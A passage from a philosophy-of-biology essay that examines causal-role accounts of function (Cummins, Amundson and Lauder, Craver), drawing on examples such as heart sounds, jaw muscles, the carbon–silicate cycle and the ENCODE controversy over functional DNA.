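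That is a problem for the idea of a threshold. The explanation of the sounds uses much of the same organisation as the explanation of transport, and adds the vibrations. If the amount of organisation determines which analyses are appropriate, it is hard to see how a threshold could admit transport and exclude the sounds. One could count only the organisation that the explanation of the sounds adds, but that would need some justification besides the wish to exclude noises.

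Even so, this analysis does not quite yield the function in the critics' favourite example, because making the two sounds is the capacity being explained, not one of the capacities that explain it. Relative to this analysis, a function of the mitral valve is to stop the backward flow abruptly and set the blood vibrating. Stopping backward flow also contributes to transport, but setting the blood vibrating does not, and it would look very odd in an anatomy textbook. Cummins is therefore still left with an unwanted function, though it belongs to the valve and isn't "making noise". His second measure makes this result likely because it favours explanations whose parts do something different in type from the whole, so a good explanation of a noise will tend not to cite parts that make noises.

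For noise-making itself to count as a function of the heart, the noise must contribute to something else in a larger system. Medicine provides such a system, since a doctor can detect a failing heart by listening to a patient's chest. An explanation of how she does this will cite the heart's capacity to make sounds that vary with its strength, the chest's capacity to transmit them and the doctor's trained hearing. Shahmohammadi and colleagues propose using the loudness of the first sound to measure how forcefully the heart contracts, and Craver allows that the heart's noises may be relevant to a diagnostic mechanism. Detecting heart failure is very different from thumping and much more sophisticated, so this analysis also does well on Cummins's measures.

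Cummins would probably accept the result, since he saw nothing odd in calling the heart a noise-maker when a psychologist's explanation depends on its thumping. Many people would agree that the heart's sounds function as a sign of its condition when a doctor is listening, but fewer would say that the function of the heart is to make those sounds. Cummins defined "functions as" and "the function of" in the same way, so he can't explain this difference by saying that one analysis is more interesting than another.

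The measures do deal with cases in which someone merely attributes a part's effect to the whole. The fox leaves a path because its paws do, and the body weighs what it does partly because the heart weighs something. In both cases the whole's effect differs little from the part's, and the explanation involves no organisation. On the threshold reading these effects are not functions, and on the permissive reading they are functions that nobody has reason to mention. But an effect produced by many organised parts will pass on either reading, whether or not it seems to deserve to be called a function. This is as true of the heart's diseases as of its sounds. A good explanation of how a heart fails may score as highly as a good explanation of how it pumps, because none of the three measures assesses the choice of which capacity to explain.

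## Amundson and Lauder: scientific practice as the restriction

Amundson and Lauder would leave the choice of capacity to working scientists. Amundson, a philosopher, and Lauder, a biologist, defend Cummins by describing research in Lauder's field, functional anatomy. They admit that Cummins's definition yields some counterintuitive functions, but they think this does no harm because scientists never carry out the analyses that would produce them.

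### The equal-treatment argument

The argument starts from how defenders of the selected-effect account had dealt with counterexamples to it. Suppose a lion came into existence by a miracle, without ancestors. Its heart would pump blood like any other lion's, but pumping would not be its function on the selected-effect account, because no past selection had favoured it for pumping. Critics also pointed out that William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, knew what hearts were for without knowing about natural selection.

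Millikan and Neander could set such examples aside because they were not analysing ordinary language. Harvey could know the heart's function without knowing what its having that function consists in, just as he could recognise gold without knowing its atomic number. Amundson and Lauder want Cummins to have the benefit of the same defence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An account of a scientific concept has to fit the way scientists use the concept, not what ordinary speakers find natural to say.
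2. The causal-role account describes a concept that scientists use, notably in functional anatomy.
3. So an odd example counts against the account only if it makes trouble for that scientific use.
4. Scientists do not analyse clouds, geological plates or body weight in Cummins's way, because such analyses would be of no interest by his own measures.
5. So those examples do not count against the account.

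Clouds and plates, unlike instant lions, are real, and many scientists study them. The argument therefore depends on step 4, a factual claim about what those scientists do. Amundson and Lauder support it by asking whether plate movements are any simpler than earthquakes. They accept that the geological structures behind an earthquake may be complex, but deny that they are organised in a way that explains the earth's capacity to quake.

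### Function and biological role in anatomy

For step 2, Amundson and Lauder rely on the vocabulary that Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert set out for anatomists in 1965. Bock and von Wahlert distinguished a part's function, which is what it can do, from its biological role, which is what the animal uses it for. The table adds selected-effect function for comparison.

| Term | What it covers | A jaw muscle in a fish that eats snails |
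|---|---|---|
| Form | The part's shape and material | Its size, fibres and points of attachment |
| Function | Physical and chemical properties that result from the form, described without mentioning the animal's environment | Contracting with a certain force and pulling two bones together |
| Biological role | What the animal does with the part in its environment | Crushing snails |
| Selected-effect function | The effect for which past selection favoured the part | Crushing snails, if selection favoured the muscle for that |

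An anatomist can measure form and function in a laboratory. She needs to know how the animal lives to identify the biological role, and needs to know about its ancestors as well to identify the selected effect. Bock and von Wahlert also observed that the parts of a complex structure usually share its biological role. Every muscle and bone in the jaw helps to crush snails, but each does something different, and anatomists want to describe these differences. Amundson and Lauder conclude that selected effects can't replace causal-role functions here unless someone shows that selection favoured each part separately for its own contribution.

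Amundson and Lauder apply Cummins's definition to a jaw that can crush things. The jaw is the containing system, and crushing is the capacity to be explained. If an adequate explanation mentions that a certain muscle can draw two bones together, then drawing them together is a function of that muscle.

The value of such an explanation depends on the jaw. Suppose a single muscle forces the two bones together, crushing whatever lies between them. Amundson and Lauder say an analysis of this jaw has very low value, because the muscle's force is hardly simpler than the crushing or different in kind from it, and there is next to no organisation. An analysis has high value if the jaw has many parts and crushes food with a complicated rolling and grinding motion, and the muscle is far too weak to crush anything by itself. The muscle shifts one bone to where the bone can support movement in one of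 several directions, and it has to do so at the right point in the cycle, in coordination with other muscles. Its own movement is in one dimension, while the jaw moves in three.

The anatomist does not need to know in either case that the fish eats snails, though that may be why she chose to study its jaw. If she later found that the fish also used its jaws to make mating sounds, she might test the muscle under new conditions, but she would not revise her account of what it does.

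This convincingly describes a science that uses something very like Cummins's concept, but it is less convincing as a restriction on the concept. An anatomist who came across the simple jaw would surely still report that the muscle's function was to close it, however easy the analysis. So a bad score on Cummins's measures is no evidence that scientists would withhold the word "function", although Amundson and Lauder treat it as such evidence in step 4.

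Bock and von Wahlert are also more liberal than Cummins. He gives a part only those functions that an explanation cites, whereas they include everything the part could do given its present form, even if the animal never does it. They suggest that an anatomist might test a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if, in life, it never shortens by more than 10 per cent. This is reasonable, because unused capacities sometimes become useful as a species evolves. But if functions are all the physical properties that result from a part's form, then the heart's mass and its capacity to throb both seem to be among its functions. Amundson and Lauder dismiss the example of the heart's mass as whimsical, yet a standard definition in the field they appeal to appears to allow it. Other anatomists are stricter, and Lauder himself had described functions as the actions of parts, which researchers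 establish by measuring how animals use them.

### Identifying a part without knowing its function

Neander and Millikan had another objection. Hearts vary in shape and number of chambers from one species to another, and a malformed heart may be unable to pump at all. Neander argued that no description of form could cover all hearts, and that they are hearts because of what they are supposed to do. If she is right, anatomists must know a part's selected effect before they can identify the part and analyse its causal role.

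Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists mostly identify parts by homology. Parts in two species are homologous if they derive from the same part in a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, although the animals use them very differently. Bird and butterfly wings are both for flying but are not homologous. The name "kneecap" describes a bone as covering the knee, but anatomists call it the patella, and they would still call it that in a species where it was too small to cover anything.

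Anatomists recognise homologous parts by comparing their structure, their connections to neighbouring parts, and their origin in the embryo. They found by comparing embryos that small bones in the mammalian ear correspond to bones in the jaws of reptiles. If they had grouped parts by use instead, they could never have discovered this, and Darwin would have lacked some of his best evidence for common descent.

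The same methods can identify deformed parts. The muscle cells of a mammal's heart join at special discs that connect them electrically, and no other tissue looks like this under a microscope. So a pathologist could identify a badly malformed heart even if it had never pumped.

Some categories do depend on function. Vertebrate and mollusc hearts are not homologous, and Amundson and Lauder concede that biologists group them together because of what the organs do. Krohs (2023), in *Function*, goes further and holds that biologists do not identify wings, legs and hearts by form alone. He may be right about these general categories, but an anatomist studying vertebrates doesn't need them, because she can find the heart, even a deformed one, before asking what it does.

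Homology therefore answers Neander's objection for most of anatomy. However, the pathologist can't use it to show that the malformed heart is failing at anything, which is a matter for other theories. It also doesn't reduce the number of functions a part has, because once she has identified a heart, she can still analyse its contribution to circulation or to noise.

### Whether the restriction depends on selection

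Amundson and Lauder also take from Millikan a theoretical reason for thinking that scientists do not give functional analyses of clouds and earthquakes. She observed that, in the actual world, only things with selected-effect functions have interesting causal-role functions. Artefacts fit the pattern because evolved organisms make them. Earthquakes and rainfall have no history of selection, so Amundson and Lauder conclude that they have no complex functional organisation.

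It is odd for a defence of non-historical functions to rely on history here. If clouds lacked functions because selection had not shaped them, selection would be the real restriction, and anyone who wanted to exclude clouds might as well put selection in the definition.

A reasonable reply is that Millikan's premise is about where complicated organisation comes from, not what "function" means. As far as anyone knows, only people make clocks, but one can explain how a clock keeps time without mentioning clockmakers. Similarly, an anatomist can explain how a jaw works without knowing how it evolved.

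Anatomists often can't find out how a trait evolved. Amundson and Lauder describe experiments in which Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of insects with very short wings. The wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but were good for warming the body. Selection may first have favoured wings for controlling temperature and only later, once they were large enough, for flying, and nobody can say when the change happened. Even in living populations it is hard to tell which trait selection is acting on, because one gene can affect many traits. If insects that stay in the air longer leave more offspring, their wings, muscles and enzymes may all change together, and perhaps their legs too. Anatomists who had to settle such questions before attributing a function to a trait could rarely do so.

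So the account itself does not depend on selection. But the reply turns Millikan's premise into a generalisation about the world, which could have exceptions. If scientists found a complicated, organised system that selection had not produced, Amundson and Lauder would have to grant that its parts have functions or exclude them because they lack a history of selection. They could hardly exclude them, since they want a concept of function free of both history and purpose.

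The premise also doesn't narrow functions within an organism. Hearts have a history of selection, but as Amundson and Lauder themselves point out, selection need not have favoured every causal property of every part. Pumping and throbbing are both effects of an organ with the right kind of past. Scientific practice doesn't separate them either, because Shahmohammadi and colleagues analysed in great detail how the heart produces sounds. Medical researchers explain diseases just as carefully. A critic who wants to exclude making noise or causing paralysis from the functions of a part would need some restriction other than what scientists find worth analysing.

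### A thermostat made of rock

Earth science provides an organised system that selection did not produce. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. Some of it dissolves in rainwater and forms a weak acid, which slowly breaks down silicate rocks. Rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea, where they end up as carbonate on the sea floor. In simplified form, the overall reaction is

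CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Here CaSiO₃ stands for silicate rock and CaCO₃ for the carbonate that stores the carbon. Some tectonic plates sink into the earth and take carbonate with them. Heat then reverses the reaction, and volcanoes release the carbon dioxide. Geologists call this the carbon–silicate cycle.

In 1981 James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting proposed that the cycle stabilises the earth's temperature. When the planet warms, more rain falls and the rocks react faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. When the planet cools, the rocks react more slowly but volcanoes keep emitting carbon dioxide at the same rate, so the gas builds up and warms the planet again. The correction takes hundreds of thousands of years or longer. This process would help explain why the early earth had liquid oceans although the sun was about 30 per cent dimmer.

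This explanation does well on Cummins's measures. Volcanoes emit gas, rain dissolves rock and plates sink. None of these processes regulates temperature, which is more sophisticated. Their organisation is essential, because regulation would fail if weathering did not speed up with warmth or if nothing returned carbon to the volcanoes. Relative to this analysis, a function of weathering is to remove carbon dioxide, and a function of plate movement is to carry carbon back down. Amundson and Lauder doubted that plate movements were simpler than earthquakes, but plate movements are certainly simpler than keeping a planet habitable for billions of years.

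Carbonate can form in this cycle without any help from organisms, and astronomers assume a similar cycle when they estimate how far from its star a planet could be and still have liquid water, whether or not anything lives there. These facts answer a defender of Millikan's premise who points out that living things take part in the cycle, since sea creatures build their shells from dissolved carbonate and plants speed up the weathering of rock. Earth scientists talk of feedbacks and thermostats more than of functions, but they still perform the kind of analysis that Amundson and Lauder claimed scientists don't perform outside biology and engineering.

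Amundson and Lauder could accept that plates have causal-role functions. This would be consistent with their view that intuitions about ordinary language don't matter. But they would have to give up step 4, and they could no longer assure the critic that the strange functions never appear in science.

The example also raises a question about what scientific practice is supposed to determine. Walker, Hays and Kasting presumably discovered an organisation that was already there. If so, the organisation determines which parts have functions, and what scientists choose to analyse is only evidence of where to find it.

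### The dispute over functional DNA

Practice within biology isn't uniform enough to settle the matter either. The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a large research project that set out to identify all the functional parts of the human genome. Its 2012 paper, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, assigned biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the genome, though many biologists had believed that most human DNA was "junk" with no function.

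The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a definite product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature. For example, a protein might bind to the DNA, or the DNA might be packed in the cell in a particular way. A sign of activity in a single cell type was enough, and the researchers examined 147 types. The total depended heavily on which signs they included, as their own figures show. (Histones are the proteins around which DNA winds, and cells modify them chemically.)

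| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the signs the project measured | 80.4% |
| The same, without RNA production and broad histone modifications | 44.2% |
| Open to a DNA-cutting enzyme, or in a region where a regulatory protein binds | 19.4% |
| Only the short sequences where regulatory proteins appear to make contact | 8.5% |
| For comparison: DNA in which selection weeds out mutations, according to earlier studies | 3–8% |

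According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, critics pointed out that a cell may copy DNA into RNA by accident, so the presence of RNA doesn't show that the DNA matters. Some, including W. Ford Doolittle and Dan Graur, added that the ENCODE consortium had counted causal-role functions, whereas biologists ordinarily use "function" to mean selected effects. If selection had favoured 80 per cent of the genome for what it does, it should also have been removing harmful mutations from that DNA, and the sequences should have changed little over evolutionary time. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of the genome appears to have changed so little. *The Case for Junk DNA* mentions complaints that the consortium's definition of function was extremely loose.

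The consortium's criterion for function was looser than Cummins's. On his definition, a stretch of DNA has a function only if its activity helps to explain some capacity of a containing system, such as a cell's capacity to make haemoglobin. A report that a protein binds to the DNA describes something the DNA can do, but doesn't yet use it to explain such a capacity. The consortium's criterion was closer to Bock and von Wahlert's, on which every physical and chemical property that results from a part's form is a function. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't follow from Cummins's account, and critics can't use it to refute him. Lamm and Veigl, in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction*, observe that the debate assumed a sharp division between evolutionary and non-evolutionary notions of function. The consortium's criterion shows that a scientist can reject evolutionary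 notions without accepting Cummins's account.

The episode is more damaging to the appeal to practice. Writing in a leading journal, hundreds of working scientists attributed functions far more freely than Cummins would, and other scientists told them they were wrong. This was a dispute over real rather than imagined cases. Amundson and Lauder's first step, that an account should fit scientific use, doesn't help when scientists disagree about that use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the project argued that its broad notion of function suited its purpose of finding DNA that might matter to medicine, whether or not selection had preserved it. That argument is about which concept scientists ought to use, and describing their current usage can't settle it.

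Members of the consortium later took a more cautious position. In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) wrote that there is no universal definition of function, and that a biochemical signature is not conclusive evidence of function. The protein GATA1 must bind at certain places for red blood cells to switch on some of their genes, but it also binds at many other places where nobody has detected any effect. Much of the RNA is present at less than about one copy per cell. Kellis and colleagues considered the project's maps far more important than any provisional estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

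However, Kellis and colleagues did not accept that selection alone gives the right answer. Mice can sometimes lose long stretches of conserved DNA without visible harm, and DNA can have an important effect without being similar across mammals. For example, proteins bind to a stretch of DNA among the haemoglobin genes and help to shut down the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. This stretch shows almost no conservation across mammals, at least partly because only primates shut down the fetal genes in this way. Here an explanation does cite what the DNA contributes to a capacity of the blood-forming cells, so the DNA has a function by Cummins's definition and not merely a biochemical signature.

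By 2020 the ENCODE consortium had tightened its wording. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined functional elements as sequences that specify a molecular product or have biochemical activities with a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (Abascal, Acosta and colleagues, 2020) listed nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in human DNA, together covering about 8 per cent of the genome, and said only that these may have functional roles. This figure doesn't directly replace the 80 per cent, because it leaves out most of the DNA that cells merely copy into RNA. To find out which candidates regulate genes, researchers have begun to edit the DNA in cells and have put about 400 of the sequences into mouse embryos to see whether they switch on a marker gene in the expected tissue.

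## Craver: a role in an organised mechanism, relative to a chosen question

Researchers who edit a candidate stretch of DNA usually know already that some protein binds to it, and want to find out what the binding does for the cell. Carl Craver's account of function concerns discoveries of this kind. He kept Cummins's definition, but thought that the three measures of explanatory interest were only symptoms of a good analysis. In his view, we may be able to use them to identify good explanations without learning what makes those explanations good.

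Craver looks for the answer in organisation. Cummins had said that parts exercise their capacities in an organised way that a flow chart could represent, but he hadn't explained what this organisation consists in or what sort of system he had in mind. Craver therefore considers only mechanisms, which are parts and their activities organised so that together they produce a regular result. He allows that the parts of other systems may have functions too, but he thinks a claim about a part's function can be only as precise as the account of organisation behind it.

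### The circulatory system and the glass of gin

A mechanism has active, spatial and temporal organisation. In the circulatory system, the active organisation is how the parts act on one another. The heart pushes the blood, the vessels carry it and the valves keep it from flowing back. The spatial organisation includes the heart's position between the veins that bring blood in and the arteries that take it away, its bellows-like shape, and a size that suits the vessels joined to it. The temporal organisation includes the order in which blood passes through the heart and lungs, and how fast and for how long each part acts.

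Scientists use these details as evidence. A part can't have a proposed role if it is in the wrong place, has the wrong shape or acts too late. Cummins had wanted an analysis to be independent of such details, and by 1983 he had a version that mentioned only capacities, not parts. Craver objects that a diagram of boxes and arrows is often too sketchy to show how anything real could fill the boxes. He thinks such diagrams are useful mainly as rough drafts.

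To make the idea of organisation more exact, Craver describes what a whole would be like without it. He takes four tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A property of a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties if:

1. it stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for one another;
2. adding or removing parts changes only its amount;
3. it stays the same when someone takes the parts apart and puts them back together;
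4. the parts don't help or hinder one another in any way that affects it.

The volume of a glass of gin passes all four tests. Stirring doesn't change it, a sip only reduces it, and the spoonfuls don't interact to produce the total. The circulatory system's delivery of oxygen fails all four. A kidney can't pump blood and a heart can't filter it, and swapping or removing almost any part would disrupt the whole.

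Craver (2015) adds in *Levels* that pure aggregates are rare and that there is a spectrum between them and mechanisms. The flow of charged particles across the membrane of a brain cell is close to a simple sum. A brain's capacity to track the animal's location depends much more on how the brain's cells interact.

Cummins's circulatory noise has one property near each end of this spectrum. If every part of the system makes its own sound, as he supposed, then the total loudness (the sound energy given off each second) is roughly the sum of the parts' contributions, but the rhythm of the heartbeat is not a sum of this kind.

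| Test for an aggregate | Volume of gin | Total loudness of the circulation | Rhythm of the heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same after rearranging or swapping parts | Yes | Nearly | No: if the valves closed in a different order, the rhythm would change |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Yes | Nearly: silencing one vessel would make the whole slightly quieter | No: without the valves that lead to the arteries, the second beat would be missing |
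| Same after taking apart and reassembling | Yes | Nearly | No: the valves need blood under pressure to close them |
| No relevant interactions | Yes | Nearly: overlapping sounds can reinforce or partly cancel each other | No: each valve closes when other parts reverse the pressure across it |

Even the loudness is close to an aggregate only if we take the sound of each part as given. In a living body, the arteries make sounds because the heart drives blood through them, so removing the heart would silence the rest of the system too. Whether a property counts as an aggregate therefore depends partly on which properties of the parts we start from.

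The tests exclude the heart's contribution to body weight. They are also more definite than Cummins's talk of complex organisation, because they correspond to experiments in which biologists remove, move and replace parts to find out how a system works. But the tests can't exclude the rhythm, and Shahmohammadi and colleagues' explanation of the heart sounds describes the kind of organisation Craver requires.

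In one respect, Craver's restriction is weaker than Cummins's measures. Craver uses "mechanism" permissively, and says that two toothpicks, one lying across the other, can act as a lever although neither could alone. By that standard, a bit of dirt that acts as a one-way valve in a pipe also belongs to a mechanism, because it interacts with the liquid and the pipe to produce a regular result, and removing it would let the liquid flow back. Cummins could at least call the analysis trivial, whereas Craver could call the mechanism simple but would still have to grant the dirt a role in it.

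It is also unclear whether Craver has fully explained what makes an analysis good. He mentions that one could divide his dog, Spike, into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of roughly equal length. Spike's running would not be an aggregate of what these sections do, since they interact and rearranging them would stop him from running. Yet a biologist would learn little from this division. Craver answers that biologists look for joints, where a fairly self-contained part meets its surroundings, and count only parts that contribute to what they want to explain. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have yet to spell out their standards for causes, parts and levels. If she is right, Craver's complaint about Cummins applies to some extent to his own account.

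### Three ways to describe what the heart does

The parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves. The heart helps circulate blood, muscle cells make the heart contract, and smaller parts make the cells contract. Craver calls such a nested series a hierarchy and distinguishes three ways of describing any activity in it.

| Description | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | How the activity fits into the mechanism one level up | By contracting, the heart drives blood around the body |
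| Isolated | What the part does at its own boundary, leaving aside the rest of the system | The heart contracts |
| Constitutive | The parts one level down that together carry out the activity | Muscle cells shorten in a coordinated way |

A contextual description can include more or less of the surroundings. Craver says that the heart distributes oxygen and calories to the body, pumps blood through the circulatory system, expels blood, and contracts. Each description presupposes less than the one before. The heart can distribute oxygen only if the blood contains some. It can pump blood through the circulatory system without oxygen, but only if the vessels connect in the right way. To expel blood, it needs only blood, and it can contract alone.

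Cummins defined a function as a capacity that an analysis picks out by its role. Craver points out that this leaves unclear whether the heart's function is contracting or what contracting contributes. Someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine, or know that a part ignites the fuel without knowing how. Craver thinks a complete account of a part's role describes both the part's activity and its contribution. Following his slogan "Up for roles, down for mechanisms", he also wants a constitutive description, which gives the mechanism behind the activity, before he regards the part as fully integrated into the hierarchy.

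In the dispute over functional DNA, a report that a protein binds to a stretch of DNA is close to an isolated description and doesn't yet give the DNA a contextual role. Craver therefore has the same reason as Cummins to reject the ENCODE consortium's first criterion for function.

The distinction helps less with heart sounds. The heart's contraction is one activity in isolation, but it has several contextual roles. It moves blood, starts the events that produce the sounds, and warms the body. A critic who wants to count only one of these roles as the heart's function still needs a way to choose which one.

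Craver thinks that a contextual description explains what a part is for. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had distinguished two ways to explain an event causally. One can describe what led up to it, such as the smoking and diet that caused John's heart disease, or the mechanism inside it. Craver adds a third, which is to show what larger mechanism the event contributes to. This doesn't require effects to act backwards in time. Someone who explains the heart's contraction by its place in the circulation mentions what happens to the blood afterwards, but doesn't claim that this made the heart contract.

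In Craver's hierarchy, a mechanism is "higher" than another only in the sense that it contains it, whereas Davies later used hierarchy to decide which systems have functional parts at all. Craver allows the series of nested mechanisms to stop at any level. The heart therefore has a role in circulating blood if circulation is the top activity, or in a doctor's diagnosis if diagnosis is.

### Where the hierarchy stops

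Craver therefore doesn't try to exclude noise-making. The heart's noises and heat are irrelevant to circulation, he says, but may be relevant to mechanisms for diagnosis or for regulating temperature. He thinks the idea that the heart is for making noise seems absurd only because we can't easily think of a mechanism that the noise serves, or of one that matters to us. The idea is less absurd once someone mentions a doctor with a stethoscope, or the possibility that a fetus's hearing develops partly in response to its mother's heartbeat. Craver admits that finding a suitable mechanism can take some contortion.

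Craver also accepts roles in disease. William Bechtel, another philosopher of mechanisms, had described the level above a system as the one at which the system is adaptive or not in its environment. Craver replaces this with any larger mechanism, whether or not it benefits anyone. High blood pressure, irregular heartbeat and hardening of the arteries all have mechanisms with several levels, and he thinks describing what the parts contribute to these is just as useful. He says the hierarchy "tops off" at whatever activity people want to understand, build, control or predict.

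Craver's explanation of the absurdity does not fit disease very well. One of his own examples of a contextual explanation is the role of cholesterol in heart attacks. Nobody has to search for this mechanism, and its importance is obvious, so neither of his two reasons for absurdity applies. Yet it still sounds absurd to say that cholesterol is for causing heart attacks, though it is natural to say that it has a role in them. Another of his examples is the role that Vesalius's anatomy book played in Harvey's discovery of the circulation, and few people would say that the book was for that. Craver gives a good account of what it is to have a role, but "what it is for" usually means something narrower.

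Valerie Hardcastle had already considered how scientists decide where to stop. According to Craver, her 1999 account of functional explanation makes the choice of the highest goal depend on accepted theories, the research community, the background of the research and even the biases of individual scientists. Her account is pragmatic in that it looks to what people are doing when they explain something. Craver thinks it fits well with his own.

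Hardcastle also made two criticisms of Cummins that might seem to apply to Craver. One was that Cummins misdescribes the functions of broken parts because he analyses how a system actually behaves. Craver replies that we attribute a function to a broken part because of how parts of that type contribute to a type of mechanism. We can recognise a diseased kidney by its position and structure, and then compare it with how the system generally works.

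Craver adds that the standard can also be the way the system preferably works, or the way it works in whatever normal or pathological mechanism we want to understand. This makes malfunction depend on the question too. Suppose a researcher wants to explain how kidney disease raises blood pressure. Relative to that mechanism, the diseased kidney is doing what its role requires. A doctor can still say the kidney is malfunctioning, because she has healthy circulation in mind, but on Craver's account her standard is no more correct than the researcher's.

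Hardcastle's other criticism was that slight differences between species would give corresponding parts different functions. Craver accepts that even small differences in a mechanism imply different roles. He suggests describing roles as more or less closely analogous, rather than asking whether they are the same. The same problem arises for any explanation, since anyone asking whether two events have the same cause must also decide how much variation to tolerate.

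Craver developed this dependence on questions in a 2013 chapter subtitled "A Perspectivalist View". Garson reports that Craver rejects the traditional opposition between mechanism and purpose there, because researchers describing a mechanism must first choose some result as its end in order to decide which parts and activities belong to it. According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (Dewhurst and Isaac 2020), Craver concludes that the world ultimately contains causal relations but no true functions, nor any standards that such functions would set. On this perspectivalist view, a part has a function only relative to a capacity that inquirers have chosen to explain.

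### Whether perspectivalism concedes the charge

Critics of Cummins had complained that, on his account, pumping is the heart's function because of what interests physiologists. Craver seems to accept this. Garson's complaint that almost nothing restricts the top capacity is accurate, and Craver wouldn't dispute it, but he rejects the assumption that a good account should restrict it.

Craver defends this dependence on a chosen question by arguing that every kind of explanation depends on background assumptions about what matters. A cardiologist may attribute John's heart disease to smoking, while a public health official attributes it to the price of cigarettes. Neither is wrong, and nobody infers that smoking isn't a cause. If such dependence is harmless in causal explanation, it is hard to see why it should be a special weakness of functions.

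The comparison with causes is a good answer to anyone who thinks that relative functions must be imaginary, but it is less good against the liberality objection. We readily accept that an illness has many causes. The critic thinks that functions are different because a part has far fewer functions than effects. Craver can deny this, but the comparison doesn't show that the critic is mistaken.

In another reply, Paul Sheldon Davies (2014), reviewing the volume that contains Craver's chapter, argues that functions can be relative to a system's capacity without depending on minds or on who chooses to study the system. Living things can stay alive for a time, and their circulatory systems contribute to this. Both facts would hold even if there were no minds.

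Davies says that Craver's view overlaps his own, and Craver could accept most of this reply, though he would have to say that research communities select among roles that already exist. But the reply makes the liberality problem plainer, because making functions independent of our interests doesn't reduce their number. Even in a world without minds, living things could die of heart failure, and their hearts would contribute to their deaths. If pumping has a function relative to staying alive whether or not anyone asks, by the same reasoning the events that lead to heart failure have functions relative to dying.

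Craver's account restricts functions once someone has chosen the top capacity. Galen, the ancient physician, thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste to the lungs, so he took the wall down the middle of the heart to be a filter. The wall is not a filter, whatever question one asks about the circulation. Craver hopes that detailed descriptions of mechanisms will guard against vague or unsupported claims, such as those about "obesity genes" and "humor centers" in the brain. They may well do so, since a scientist who announces a centre for humour ought to be able to say what enters it, what it does and what it passes on. This restriction removes false and empty claims about roles, but the liberality objection is mostly about true ones.

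Garson instead prefers a narrower sense of "mechanism", in which there can be a mechanism only for a function. A dolphin's fin can catch in a net, but it is not a mechanism for getting caught, and heart disease is what happens when the mechanism for circulating blood breaks down. He argues that thinking of diseases as broken mechanisms helps researchers connect what they know about a disease's causes with what they know about normal function. Craver couldn't adopt this sense to exclude noise and disease, because he uses mechanisms to explain what functions are. He would first need some other account of which activities are functions, and that account would already exclude noise and disease.

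### Whether levels depend on perspective too

Many philosophers of mechanisms, including Craver, hold that mechanisms have real levels. Dewhurst and Isaac argue that this view is inconsistent with treating functions as perspectival.

Their reason is that functions come first when someone divides a system into parts. A grandfather clock seems to have obvious parts, such as gears, weights and a cabinet, but one could also divide it into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. Someone who wants to know how it keeps time will pick out the gears, while someone who uses it as a doorstop will care more about how heavy it is. Dewhurst and Isaac then add the principle, which Craver had defended with Bechtel, that causes and their effects are always on the same level. For example, the pigment in the eye's cone cells doesn't cause the eye to turn light into nerve signals, because the pigment's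 response is part of that process. So if people asking different questions pick out different causal interactions, they may also put the same things on different levels.

Dewhurst and Isaac's main example comes from brain cells. One neuron usually makes another fire by releasing a chemical across the small gap between them. The first neuron acts on the second, so they are on the same level. Neurons can also influence one another through ephaptic coupling, in which a group of active neurons creates an electromagnetic field that can change how a nearby neuron fires. In one experiment they describe, Chiang and colleagues cut through tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, so that chemical signals could not cross. Slow waves of activity still spread through the tissue, and a computer model showed how an electric field could carry them.

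Dewhurst and Isaac place the field one level above the neurons that generate it. Since the field acts on the target neuron, it must be on the same level as the target. If the neuron that sends the chemical signal also belongs to the group that generates the field, it is on the same level as the target when we explain the chemical signal, but one level below the target when we explain the field's influence.

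Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, state the condition that this example breaks. For any part x, let F(x) be its family, meaning everything that x helps to compose and everything that helps to compose x, through any number of steps. Let [x] be its peer group, meaning x itself and everything connected to it by a chain of causal interactions. In a strict hierarchy, nothing belongs to both:

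F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅ for every x

The sending neuron p and the field E both act on the target q, so a chain of interactions connects p with E, and E is in [p]. But p also helps to compose E, so E is in F(p) as well. The two sets overlap, and there is no strict hierarchy.

The 2021 paper makes the problem more general than the first version did. Dewhurst and Isaac had originally said that a philosopher who believed in real functions could avoid it by treating one of the two processes as the neurons' true function. They now argue that both processes may help explain a single phenomenon, the firing of one neuron as part of a computation, so the levels can conflict even after the question is fixed. This argument requires ephaptic coupling to have a role in healthy brains. They cite evidence that it does, but note that its importance is disputed. They no longer attribute the view they criticise to Craver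 or any other individual. If the revised argument works, it is a problem for strict hierarchies in general, and giving up perspectivalism would not by itself solve it.

Craver can reply from *Levels*, where he defines levels by composition and not by causal interaction. One activity is at a lower level than another only if it is a component of the other. Two activities in the same mechanism are at the same level if neither is a component of the other, and Craver says that this sameness has no further significance. On this definition, p is below E, yet q is at the same level as both. Craver explicitly allows such cases and thinks they are a problem only for someone who expects every item to have one definite level.

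Dewhurst and Isaac respond that levels of composition alone can't distinguish a mechanism from any other collection of parts and causes. That is true, but Craver doesn't need levels to make this distinction, because he can appeal to Wimsatt's tests and to whether the parts contribute to the result.

One could also question whether neurons compose the field. It seems more natural to say that electric currents in the neurons produce it, as a current in a wire produces a magnetic field around it. In that case, E is an effect of p and not a whole that contains it, so the example no longer breaks the condition, though there may be better examples that do.

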